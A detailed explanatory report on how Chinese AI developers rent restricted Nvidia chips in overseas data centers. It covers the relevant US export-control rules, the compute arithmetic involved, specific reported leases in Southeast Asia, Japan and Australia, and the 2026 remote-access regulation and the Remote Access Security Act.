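# Renting overseas cloud compute as a substitute for importing restricted AI chips

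## What is restricted and what it means to rent it

Companies that are barred from buying the most powerful American AI chips, most of them Chinese, have rented the same chips in data centers outside their own countries. The customer uses the chips over a network, an arrangement known as remote access. Such rentals were perfectly legal under US law in May 2026, according to *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment. Since 19 November 2026, a new regulation, the remote-access rule, has required licenses for data centers that supply large amounts of computing to companies based in China and other countries under a US arms embargo.

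A company that rents compute runs its work on someone else's machines. The seller may be able to see some of that work, has reasons to find out who the customer is (customer identification, or "know your customer"), and can end the service. These conditions seem to make it hard to run a covert program, meaning an AI effort whose existence, size or purpose its owner hides from a government or inspectorate that would object. How hard depends a lot on the kind of rental, because the seller does nearly everything in some arrangements and little more than keep the machines powered in others.

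### What the chips do

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models. A model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and using it mostly involves multiplying grids of numbers and adding the products. A general-purpose processor does a few of these calculations at a time, while an accelerator has thousands of small units that work simultaneously. In Nvidia's H100, a chip announced in 2022 and still commonly used for comparison, the most important units perform what Nvidia calls matrix multiply-accumulate. In this field, "compute" means both the capacity of a set of chips and the amount of calculation done with it.

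Training sets the weights. The developer runs the model on a batch of examples, measures the error in its output, slightly adjusts every weight in the direction that would have reduced that error, and repeats this over a very large amount of data. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report training runs of more than 10^26 operations to the government. The University of Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100* lists the chip's peak speed as about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. If an H100 sustained 40 percent of that speed, it would need about 8,000 years to perform 10^26 operations, and 25,000 of them would need just under four months.

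Those 25,000 chips have to work together. Each holds part of the model or part of the data, and at every step they have to exchange results before any of them can continue, so a slow connection leaves expensive chips idle. They therefore run in a cluster, which joins thousands of accelerators, usually in one place, with networking equipment that is a large part of the cost. In the US export rules, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls (BIS), similarly described typical supercomputers as thousands of cores working in parallel at one location over a high-speed link, and excluded computers joined over long distances through the internet.

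Running a finished model, called inference, uses chips differently from training. Each request occupies a handful of chips for seconds or minutes and does not depend on the others, so an operator can spread the work over many sites. A popular service may still need more chips in total than training the model did. Training and inference have also become harder to separate. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and the developer adjusts its weights according to which attempts succeeded. The attempts are inference, although their purpose is training.

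A frontier program, one that trains and improves models at or near the strongest in existence, needs both kinds of work, along with many experiments that never become products. Any particular rental can be judged against those needs. Tan considers a cluster of about 2,300 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, rented by a Shanghai start-up, and judges it large enough to fine-tune a frontier model (adjust an existing one with a little more training) but orders of magnitude too small to train a new one. That is right for the largest training runs but overstates the shortfall for smaller ones. Even 2,300 of the older H100s would perform 10^26 operations in about three and a half years on the assumptions just used, and Blackwell chips are considerably faster. Training on a cluster of that size would still be slow, and a model released a year late is usually behind its competitors.

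### What the United States restricts

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to require licenses for exports to China of the most capable AI chips, the computers that contain them and much of the equipment for making the chips. A year later it tightened the rules to catch chips that had fallen just under the first thresholds and extended the license requirement to more countries through which chips might pass. It also applied the requirement to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a "D:5 country", meaning one under a US arms embargo, such as China. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system, but in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. In January 2026 BIS made possible some sales to China of chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200. BIS's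 *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) then formally withdrew the Diffusion Rule, required licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil (companies with US headquarters are exempt if the exporter files reports), and introduced the conditions on remote access. A separate register, the Entity List, names foreign parties that may not receive controlled US goods without a license.

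These controls apply to goods. A license covers the export of a chip from the United States, its reexport from one foreign country to another, or its transfer to a new user or use within a foreign country. The rules also cover chips that foreign factories make with US technology, including Nvidia products manufactured in Taiwan. In 2023 CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, explained that BIS regarded providing cloud computing as a service, which the regulations did not control. If a Malaysian company lawfully bought accelerators and installed them near Kuala Lumpur, an engineer in Shanghai could log in to them without any chip crossing a border. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* accordingly lists "third-party computing" among the parts of the chip supply chain that remained open to China.

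To decide which chips count as advanced, BIS uses a measure called total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, added up over all the processing units on the chip.

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. The formula includes a factor of 2 because the industry counts each step as two operations, a multiplication and an addition, so 2 × MacTOPS is normally the figure on a data sheet. Bit length is the size in bits of the numbers being multiplied. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest resulting TPP counts.

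There is one trap. Chipmakers like to advertise speeds "with sparsity", a technique in which the chip skips some of the arithmetic when the model's numbers include zeros in a regular pattern. As NVIDIA describes it, this doubles the performance of the standard operations. BIS counts only the undoubled, or dense, rate. For the main data-center version of the H100, the University of Tübingen ML Cloud gives 3,958 trillion operations per second at 8 bits with sparsity, and notes that the dense value is half:

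3,958 ÷ 2 = 1,979, and 1,979 × 8 = 15,832.

The 16-bit calculation gives the same result (1,979 ÷ 2 × 16 = 15,832) because the chip runs half as fast on numbers twice as long. At 64 bits, its best rate is 67 trillion operations per second, which gives only 4,288, but the rules use the higher result. The H100's result is therefore more than three times 4,800, the main threshold for a controlled chip.

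TPP measures only a chip's peak arithmetic performance. It leaves out how fast the chip can fetch data from memory and how well it works with other chips, both of which matter in training. BIS's 2023 rule added a second test, performance density, which divides TPP by the area of the chip's silicon, because a buyer could otherwise assemble the same computing power from a larger number of smaller chips. TPP is convenient because it can be added across chips. A thousand H100s have an aggregate TPP of about 15.8 million. The remote-access rule sets its threshold at an aggregate TPP of 12 million, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's analysis, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). About 758 H100s reach that threshold.

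### The forms of rental

Renting a chip can involve several companies. The host owns the building and its power supply. The provider sells access to the chips and may also own the building. Some providers are general cloud companies such as Microsoft or Google, and others are neoclouds, newer firms that mainly rent out AI chips and often lease their floor space from a host. The same hall of servers can therefore be leased space to the host and a cloud service to the customer.

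In the simplest arrangement, called colocation, the customer brings its own servers and leases space, power and cooling. Because the customer must supply the chips, colocation doesn't help a company that is barred from buying them. It matters here mainly because so many providers lease space for their own servers this way.

With bare servers ("bare metal"), the provider owns the machines and rents out whole ones with little or nothing installed. The customer chooses the operating system and everything that runs on it. The provider still controls the network switches and the small management processor through which it can restart or wipe a server, and its staff replace failed parts. In a managed cloud, the provider also runs the software that divides machines among customers, schedules their jobs and stores their data, so the customer gets a working environment and has much less to maintain.

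A cluster built for one tenant suits frontier training best. The provider buys thousands of accelerators to one customer's order, connects them as a single system and commits them to that customer for years. Tan reports that Chinese customers have reserved much of the new capacity in Southeast Asia on contracts of five to seven years, which is longer than most owners expect an accelerator to remain among the most advanced. The contract sets out who administers what, and the provider may supply anything from bare servers to a fully managed service.

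In the last form, the customer controls no chips and only sends text or other inputs to a finished model through a programming interface (an API) and receives its outputs. Some developers let customers fine-tune a model this way, and the outputs can serve as training material for another model, but nobody can train a large new model from scratch through such an interface.

| Form | Who holds the chips | Who administers them | Who can switch them off |
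|---|---|---|---|
| Leased space (colocation) | The customer owns them; they stand in the host's building | The customer | The customer; the host, by cutting power or network |
| Bare servers | The provider | The customer, from the operating system up; the provider, below it | The provider; the host, if a separate company |
| Managed cloud | The provider | Mostly the provider; the customer controls its own jobs and data | The provider; the host, if a separate company |
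| Cluster built for one tenant | Usually the provider | Provider or customer, as the contract divides it | The provider; the host, if a separate company |
| Access to a finished model | The model's developer or its cloud provider | The developer or its cloud provider | The developer can close the account; whoever runs the chips can stop them |

The last column covers only the physical and technical ability to stop the machines. A company with that ability may not have the right to use it, or may not want to lose the income. In every row, including colocation, someone other than the customer can stop the machines. The second-to-last column varies far more, and a provider can see much less when the customer administers its own servers.

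### What renting is not

Smuggling puts the chips themselves in the barred country, where the seller can't reach them and no provider abroad can turn them off. The same user can rely on both smuggling and renting. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*, a commentary on the 2023 rule, cites research saying that China's top nuclear weapons laboratory obtained restricted chips through smuggling and also rented them through the cloud. It put the number of restricted chips already in China at 40,000 to 50,000.

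Buying chips through a foreign subsidiary looks more like renting, and an outside observer may not be able to tell the two apart. In 2023 BIS cited credible reports that Chinese companies were using foreign subsidiaries to buy controlled chips and running data centers outside China with them. BIS responded with the headquarters test, which requires the Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company to get a license just as its parent would. The subsidiary could still rent the same kind of chips from a Malaysian provider that had bought them. The test also didn't cover sales inside the United States, because they are not exports. CSET noted that a Chinese cloud company could therefore equip a data center in Virginia with controlled accelerators.

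Finally, a Chinese company can buy chips that the rules permit. For some years that meant versions Nvidia had designed for China to stay under the thresholds. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, when they are exported from the United States to users in China and Macau. The conditions include independent testing and a cap on volume at half of US sales. Blackwell chips don't fall under both limits, but the H100 does, with a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 3,350 gigabytes per second, even though the 2022 controls had kept it out of China. The rule, issued in January, kept the presumption of denial for Chinese-owned companies outside China, so a Chinese firm had a better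 chance of a license for H200s in Shanghai than in Johor. Renting was the obvious lawful way for it to get H200s in Johor or Blackwell chips anywhere.

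## How firms barred from buying chips have rented them abroad

Most public information about these rentals comes from a few newspapers and news agencies, whose reporters relied mostly on unnamed sources. Many companies did not answer questions, and those that did usually defended their deals as lawful without denying them. Other outlets that retold the stories sometimes got important details wrong, including which country the chips were in.

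### The first reports, 2023 and 2024

In March 2023 the Financial Times reported that iFlytek, a Chinese speech-recognition company on the Entity List since 2019, was renting access to Nvidia's A100, the predecessor of the H100. The number of chips was never made public. iFlytek may have rented them within China, because Chinese cloud companies still had A100s from before the October 2022 controls. The newspaper's sources said SenseTime, a facial-recognition company also on the Entity List, had bought restricted components through intermediaries, so it is an example of buying rather than renting, although later accounts often group it with iFlytek.

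The next well-known customer was ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. In June 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that ByteDance was renting H100s from Oracle in data centers inside the United States. This was lawful because the chips never left the country. Oracle knew who its customer was, since it already stored the data of TikTok's American users. "Overseas" here means outside China, and for a time Chinese firms could rent the chips in the United States as well as in countries such as Malaysia.

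### Leases in Southeast Asia

By 2025 the largest Chinese developers were training their main models this way. The Irish Times' *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) reprints a Financial Times investigation from that November, in which two people with direct knowledge said Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in data centers across Southeast Asia. Alibaba makes the Qwen models and ByteDance makes Doubao, both among the world's strongest at the time. The sources said offshore training had increased steadily since April 2025, when the Trump administration moved to restrict sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China.

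The firms usually leased data centers that non-Chinese companies owned and operated. A Singapore-based operator told the newspaper that coming there was an obvious choice for anyone who needed the best chips, and that "it's all legally compliant". The newspaper did not report how many chips were involved or name any providers. Alibaba and ByteDance did not respond to requests for comment, and Nvidia declined to comment.

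The same sources said some work stayed in China. Chinese companies may not move private data out of the country, so a developer adapting a model to a Chinese client's own records has to train it there. For inference, many were turning to Chinese chips. Developers therefore rented abroad mostly for the heaviest training, plus some inference for customers outside China. DeepSeek, a leading developer whose low-cost models had drawn worldwide attention early in 2025, managed without renting abroad. It was training in China on a large stock of Nvidia chips from before the bans, and Huawei engineers were stationed at its headquarters to help it move to Chinese chips.

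### Clusters bought for one customer

Alibaba and ByteDance have large leases, but few details about them have been reported. Reporters have described two other arrangements in enough detail to follow the chips from seller to user.

The first is the cluster of about 2,300 Blackwell chips that Tan judged too small for training a new frontier model. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health, rents it from Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, an Indonesian telecommunications company. The Wall Street Journal traced the deal in November 2025, and Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* sets out the chain of sales. Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, a server maker in California. Aivres found INF Tech as a client for Indosat, and once INF Tech signed, Indosat bought 32 racks of Nvidia's GB200 system for about $100 million. The racks, which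 hold 72 chips each (2,304 in total), were in Jakarta by October 2025.

The chips stayed in Jakarta, but PC Gamer's account of the investigation said they "made their way to China", which confuses renting with smuggling.

Lawyers told the Journal that the arrangement was completely legal. None of Indosat, INF Tech and Fudan University in Shanghai was on the Entity List. INF Tech's founder, Qi Yuan, also heads an AI institute at Fudan, and university representatives reportedly took part in the negotiations. Critics objected that Beijing can compel any Chinese company to cooperate with the state, whatever its current business. They also objected to the seller, Aivres. According to PC Gamer, Inspur owns a third of Aivres's parent company, and Washington blacklisted Inspur in 2023 over claims that it had worked on supercomputers for the Chinese military. INF Tech replied that it does no research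 with military applications and complies with US export controls. Indosat's chief executive, Vikram Sinha, said that American and Chinese customers face the same regulation, and Nvidia said that its compliance team had cleared its partners before they received anything.

The second arrangement is several times larger. MEXC's *Tencent uses Datasection’s Osaka and Sydney data centers* (2025) retells a December 2025 Financial Times report on Datasection, a Japanese company that sold marketing services until it moved into AI data centers in 2024. In July 2025 Datasection agreed to buy 5,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, a Blackwell model, for $272 million. It planned to run them near Osaka under a three-year, $406 million contract with a customer it described as one of the world's largest cloud companies. A second three-year contract, worth $800 million, followed for a site in Sydney. The first 10,000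 chips there, of the newer B300 model, were to cost $521 million. People familiar with the deals said the Osaka customer was Tencent, the Chinese internet company, and that Tencent would probably be the main user in Sydney too.

The retelling is almost certainly wrong to place all of Datasection's first 15,000 chips in Japan. The 5,000 chips for Osaka and 10,000 for Sydney add up to 15,000, and DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese trade publication, also reports 10,000 B300s in Sydney. Over three years (26,280 hours), the Osaka contract comes to about $3.09 per chip per hour, and the Sydney contract comes to $3.04 if it covers 10,000 chips. Because these rates are so close, the $800 million Sydney contract probably pays for the first 10,000 chips, not the "tens of thousands" that Datasection eventually hoped to install there.

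The contracts ran through a Tokyo company called NowNaw, so Tencent was not Datasection's direct customer on paper. Datasection said this arrangement protected client data. Its chief executive, Norihiko Ishihara, referred only to a "major customer", and when Barron's asked him about Tencent he answered, according to Asianet Newsable, "I don't say yes; I don't say no." Tencent said its use of cloud services was "both transparent and legal". Datasection said its projects complied with all applicable laws, and Ishihara said the company had obtained approvals from Nvidia and the US Commerce Department for the use of the chips. If so, the US government knew about the project, but not necessarily who the user would be.

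Lin Qingyuan, an analyst at Bernstein Research, thought renting abroad might remain more attractive even after the White House agreed to allow a weaker Nvidia chip into China. Ishihara said that 5,000 B200s had been enough to support AI models less than half a year earlier, but that 10,000 now "should be the minimum requirement". A customer whose needs double that quickly may prefer renting on a three-year contract, with an option to extend it by two years, to owning the machines. Datasection, the provider, could cancel the contract if the rules tightened.

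### Rented servers and suitcases of data

A smaller case from Malaysia shows much more of the daily work. In early March 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase, according to *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* (Huang and Lin, Wall Street Journal, June 2025). The drives held 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video clips for training a model. The engineers' employer, which the reporters did not name, had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data center. Such servers normally hold eight chips each, so the total would be about 2,400 chips.

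The engineers said they chose to fly because sending so much data over the internet could take months. Sending 80 terabytes would take about two and a half months at 100 megabits per second, but about a week at a gigabit per second. Before anyone left, the company spent more than eight weeks preparing the data and adjusting the training program, since large changes would be difficult once the data was abroad. The engineers later carried home several hundred gigabytes of results, including the model's weights. At two bytes per weight, 300 gigabytes is enough for a model with 150 billion weights, so this was a serious project but not an especially large one by 2025 standards.

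Some of the participants did try to avoid attention. The company had first used the same data center in July 2024 through a subsidiary in Singapore. Late that year, as Nvidia and its vendors audited the end users of their chips more strictly, the data center asked the company to work through a Malaysian entity instead, which both companies thought might attract less scrutiny. The company then registered one in Kuala Lumpur. The engineers also split the drives among four suitcases to avoid raising suspicion at customs.

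Huang and Lin write that layers of intermediaries between Nvidia and the Chinese users make it hard to tell whether anyone broke a rule. In May 2025, after the March trip, the Commerce Department warned American companies to take steps against customers who used US chips to train Chinese models. Malaysia's trade ministry did not respond to the Journal, but it announced the following week that it was verifying the report, according to Fortune (2025). Thea Kendler, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department under President Biden, said Chinese companies' remote use of American chips had been a consistent concern there.

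Huang and Lin also found that a Beijing technology company had taken over a lease on 200 servers that another Malaysian data center had intended for an American cloud company. They spoke to an investor who had put $5 million into a fund that found customers in China, Singapore and Indonesia, then bought hundreds of Nvidia servers for Malaysia. He said the fund's managers had convinced him to move fast "before the rules tighten up".

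### Moonshot and the training of Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, released Kimi K3 in July 2026. The model is widely seen as one of China's strongest, but where Moonshot trained it has not been publicly confirmed. Four separate, easily confused reports connect the company with restricted Nvidia chips.

The only one that bears on Kimi K3 is an accusation from the White House. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, who directs its Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote on X that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300, another Blackwell product, and had accessed GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) quotes him, but its headline drops "likely" and replaces "its AI models" with K3. Kratsios's wording also leaves open whether Moonshot rented the Thai chips or owned them, which matters a great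 deal legally because buying them required a license and renting them did not. Neither Moonshot nor Nvidia responded to requests for comment on the post, although Stan (2026), in *White House*, notes that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed with the accusation.

Kratsios also accused Moonshot of building K3 by distilling Fable, a model from the American developer Anthropic. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, so Moonshot would have needed only access to the finished model. He said Moonshot ran a large-scale internal platform for distillation and switched between means of access to avoid detection. If so, Moonshot got some of the benefit of American compute without renting chips.

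The other three reports came out in November 2026 and concern later deals or attempts. Bloomberg found financing documents for a rental of 32 servers with B300 chips that Moonshot had apparently agreed in August, a month after K3's release. The servers were in Qingyang, in western China, so the rental was not offshore. According to *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026), the owner was a Beijing company that describes itself on its website as a drone distributor, and it had bought the servers from a company that mainly sells alcoholic drinks. Moonshot disputed the documents, saying it had no business relationship with the owner and had not taken part in the financing. After Bloomberg asked for comment, the records no longer mentioned Moonshot. Nvidia and Super Micro, which made the servers, said they do no business with the firms involved.

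The price in those documents helps explain why Chinese companies look abroad. The contract was worth 432 million yuan, about $65 million, or $2 million per server. Bloomberg estimated that this was roughly four and a half times the going rate in the United States. A company that could rent the same chips in Jakarta or Osaka at near the normal price would save most of the cost.

Hess (2026) reported on 6 November that Moonshot wanted remote access to Nvidia chips in Europe (*Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*). American law did not then prevent cloud companies from selling such access. Moonshot had also arranged to use Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center for $150 million, which would rent about 1,900 chips for three years at Datasection's rates. Two people told The Information that Moonshot gave up the deal in the week the United States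 announced the remote-access rule (*China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*).

### Who knew

In nearly all of these cases, the provider knew it had a Chinese customer and usually knew which one. Indosat bought its racks because INF Tech had signed. Datasection dealt through an intermediary, but its chief executive expressed no doubt about who the major customer was. Even in the case with the most concealment, the Malaysian data center had itself proposed the local entity. It wanted to avoid questions from Nvidia and its vendors, and the engineers also wanted to avoid questions from customs officers.

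These rentals are good evidence that a company can replace chips it is barred from buying with rented ones, for serious training as well as inference, but they offer little evidence that it could do so in secret. The customers were doing ordinary commercial work under rules that mostly allowed it, and a company has little reason to deceive a provider that wants its business. The distillation allegation against Moonshot comes closest to a test, because the provider in that case would have objected. But it concerns access to a finished model, which cannot replace a training cluster.

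It is hard to conclude much more from the record because it omits any rentals that stayed secret. Reporters learned of these deals from people involved in them and, in some cases, from corporate filings. The larger deals involved many people who could have talked. The Jakarta cluster, for example, involved a chipmaker, a server maker, a telecommunications company, a start-up and a university, and newspapers reported on it about a month after the servers were in place. The number of smaller rentals that never reached a reporter is unknown.

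### How much compute the rentals supply

The reported numbers of chips can at least be compared with what frontier training needs. According to Nvidia's published figures, an H100 performs about 990 trillion dense operations per second on 16-bit numbers, a B200 or B300 about 2,250 trillion, and each chip in a GB200 rack about 2,500 trillion. The table uses these rates to show how many H100s each cluster is equivalent to and how long it would need for 10^26 operations, again at 40 percent of peak speed.

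| Customer | Provider and place | Chips | Equivalent in H100s | Time for 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech | Indosat, Jakarta | 2,304 in GB200 racks | 5,800 | 16 months |
| Tencent, as reported | Datasection, Osaka | 5,000 B200s | 11,400 | 8 months |
| Tencent, as the expected main user | Datasection, Sydney | 10,000 B300s | 22,700 | 4 months |
| Unnamed developer | Unnamed data center, Malaysia | About 2,400, type unknown | 2,400 if they were H100s | 40 months |

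Developers who train partly with 8-bit numbers would need less time. Only the Sydney order could complete a run of that size in about the time a developer would want to spend on it, though the leading American developers have since gone well beyond 10^26 operations. All four clusters are far above the roughly 758 H100s at which the remote-access rule begins to apply.

The three Blackwell clusters are together equivalent to about 40,000 H100s. Chinese companies had therefore rented or ordered at least that much abroad by the end of 2025, and surely well over that, because the figure includes nothing for Alibaba or ByteDance. An upper limit is much harder to set. Huang and Lin report a 2025 estimate by the real-estate company Jones Lang LaSalle that Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia together had nearly 2,000 megawatts of data-center capacity. An H100 with its share of the server draws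 about 1.3 kilowatts, so 2,000 megawatts could in principle run about 1.5 million of them. But most of that capacity ran ordinary computing, and much of the rest served non-Chinese customers.

Malaysia imported $3.4 billion of AI chips and other processors from Taiwan in March and April 2025, more than in all of 2024. At the roughly $53,000 per chip that Datasection paid, this would buy about 64,000 Blackwell chips, but the total includes other processors, and trade data don't identify the chips' users. The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia's gear* cites a forecast by the consultancy SemiAnalysis that nearly half of the data-center capacity planned for 2027 in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, would include AI processors. This forecast also covers customers of every nationality.

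I think Chinese companies were renting the equivalent of well over 40,000 H100s, and perhaps a few hundred thousand, but the upper part of that range is little better than a guess. EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026) noted that BIS did not quantify the computing involved when it announced the remote-access rule.

Smuggled chips are counted separately, and estimates of them also vary enormously with the method. SemiAnalysis puts the total at hundreds of thousands, according to Stan. C4ADS (2026), a research group that works from public records, found only 56 restricted chips in six months of purchases by Chinese universities and research institutions, along with 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million between 2023 and 2025. It counted only chips that the documents mentioned explicitly, and it considers its figures almost certainly too low.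 American prosecutors described a much larger flow in a single case in March 2026, when they charged a co-founder of Super Micro and two others with conspiring to divert servers to China through a Southeast Asian company. The company had bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers, and prosecutors say a substantial portion reached China. The defendants have not been convicted.

### The rush of November 2026

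By autumn 2026, companies that depended on rented chips had reason to think the supply might end. On 7 November, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that Nvidia had begun to require foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51 percent of their revenue outside China. The next day, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted to an extramarital affair. The New York Times reported that the woman was a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under scrutiny over Chinese access to Nvidia chips, and that US authorities had concluded she was a Chinese intelligence asset. China denied the intelligence allegation, and Reuters could not verify it.

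On 12 November Reuters reported that Chinese AI companies were trying to rent Nvidia capacity outside China before Washington could react. The story, republished by AsiaOne as *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026), relies on three unnamed sources. A major Chinese cloud provider had discussed internally whether to lock in capacity abroad, and some companies had asked data-center operators about reserving it. Two of the three sources said that smaller AI laboratories were considering similar steps, including approaching large providers in Southeast Asia. The companies feared that the scandal would help the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give the Commerce Department authority over remote use of restricted technology. The House of Representatives had passed the bill 369 to 22 in January, and it was pending in the Senate.

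The word "rush" may overstate what happened. Reuters described discussions and inquiries but no signed contracts or numbers of chips, and the companies had very little time to turn inquiries into contracts. They were watching the Senate, but BIS didn't wait for it and announced its own rule on 16 November, four days after the Reuters report.

However, Moonshot then retreated from Indonesia, and CNBC reported that sellers of Nvidia chips had told neoclouds they would supply no chips if any of the capacity went to Chinese firms (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*). That is stricter than Nvidia's reported revenue test, under which a provider could still have earned almost half its income from China. Reuters, citing unnamed sources, reported that by early December Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were moving part of their 2027 budgets to Chinese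 chip suppliers. The shift covered leased computing as well as chip purchases (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026, *Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance move part of 2027 Nvidia budgets*).

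## Whether using a chip remotely counts as exporting it

American export law governs the movement of goods, software and technology, where "technology" means information such as a design or a manufacturing method. An export can be electronic, so an engineer who emails a controlled blueprint to a colleague abroad has exported it. But a customer who rents a server in Johor and logs in remotely receives no chip and no chip design. The customer sends data and instructions and gets back results, such as the weights of a trained model.

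In January 2009, BIS issued an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through a grid or a cloud was not subject to its regulations, and it reaffirmed that position in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS reasoned similarly that a company could keep a program on an American server and let foreigners use it from abroad without exporting it, provided that they couldn't download the program and received no code, license key or controlled technology. On this view, an item is exported only if someone abroad receives it.

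For most goods that is a sensible test. Unlike a renter, the holder of a chip can resell it, study it, build it into a weapon and keep using it after a dispute with the seller. Tan mentions autonomous weapons as a use that still requires the chips themselves. But possession adds very little for training a model, because the developer wants the calculations and renting provides all of them. The main argument for controlling remote access, as Tan presents it, is that restricting the sale of a chip makes little sense if anyone can rent its computing power.

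### From the owner of the chips to their user

BIS first restricted data centers by ownership. The headquarters test in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect on 17 November 2023, covered a Chinese-owned data center in Malaysia but not a Malaysian-owned one with a Chinese tenant.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 tried to limit how many chips reached most countries. According to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025), a country subject to the limits could receive chips with a combined TPP of 790 million from 2025 through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s at 15,832 TPP each. BIS could raise the allocation by up to 100 percent for a government that made security commitments. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* explains that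 smaller orders had a separate allowance of 26.9 million TPP per recipient per year, or about 1,700 H100s. An operator that wanted more could apply for approved status. Kelley Drye notes that BIS redesigned this approval program because one company may own a data center while others guard it, own the chips, secure the network or use the compute.

The Diffusion Rule, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, also addressed remote use indirectly, by adding a control on the weights of certain advanced models whose developers had not published them. Weights are information, so export law can cover them more easily than it can cover remote access. Trade Compliance Resource Hub reports that the rule paired this control with a new "red flag", an official warning sign, for companies that rent out computing infrastructure. The weights control applied to weights that might leave a data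 center after a training run and did not restrict the rental itself.

The rule formally took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies did not have to comply until 15 May, according to Faegre Drinker (2025). Days before that date, amid protests from industry and allied governments, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it.

The Diffusion Rule had moved the 2023 headquarters requirement for the most powerful chips into a different section of the regulations and merged it with the new worldwide license requirement. After BIS announced that it would stop enforcing the worldwide requirement, exporters asked whether the headquarters requirement still applied, according to CM Trade Law, a blog by the law firm Crowell & Moring. If it didn't, Chinese subsidiaries in much of Southeast Asia could have bought Blackwell chips without a license.

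BIS answered a year later, on 31 May 2026, with guidance saying that the headquarters requirement had applied all along because it predated the Diffusion Rule. *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026) describes one concession. "Bona fide operators" of data centers, a term BIS did not define, did not have to stop using chips they already had "until further notice", provided they otherwise followed the regulations. Rosenbaum and Levitt also describe a Government Accountability Office decision that had added to the confusion earlier in May. The office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, found that the announcement of non-enforcement was itself a rule and could not formally take effect until BIS submitted it to Congress. This changed little in practice, since the office can't make BIS enforce anything.

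The May guidance settled who could receive chips but did not address who could rent access to them. Tan argues that BIS already had the power to restrict foreign cloud services by attaching conditions to chip licenses, but had not done so. A partial exception is the January 2026 rule on chip sales to China, which requires the recipient to screen its customers rigorously and prevent remote access by unauthorized parties (Federal Register, 2026). However, that condition covers people who log in to chips inside China, whereas Congress was worried about people in China using chips located abroad.

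Tan suggests the restraint was deliberate. A government can cut off cloud access only once, and if it does so early, it gives up a threat it might need more later. Beijing can also retaliate. When the United States extended export controls to majority-owned subsidiaries of restricted Chinese companies in 2025, China restricted exports of rare earths, and both governments then suspended their measures for a year.

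### The Remote Access Security Act

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS its power over commercial exports and covers exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country. The Remote Access Security Act would add remote access to that list. A first version passed the House in 2024 but stalled in the Senate. The House passed the current version by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*.

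The bill would allow BIS to regulate remote access to chips, but would not by itself stop anyone from renting one. Tan explains that cloud providers would not have to verify that their customers were unrestricted or licensed until BIS issued regulations, after which they would face civil and criminal penalties for failing to do so. According to Bill Sponsor's *Remote Access Security Act*, the Commerce Department would have to keep congressional committees informed of planned regulations but would not need their approval.

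The House and Senate versions differ on whose access this power would cover. The House bill covers network access by "a foreign person", according to a Congressional Research Service summary on Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act*. The U.S. Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025), which two Republicans and two Democrats introduced that December, covers only a "foreign person of concern". This term includes the governments of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, companies located there or with a parent there, and anyone else under those governments' jurisdiction. The Senate bill would not cover a Canadian university renting chips.

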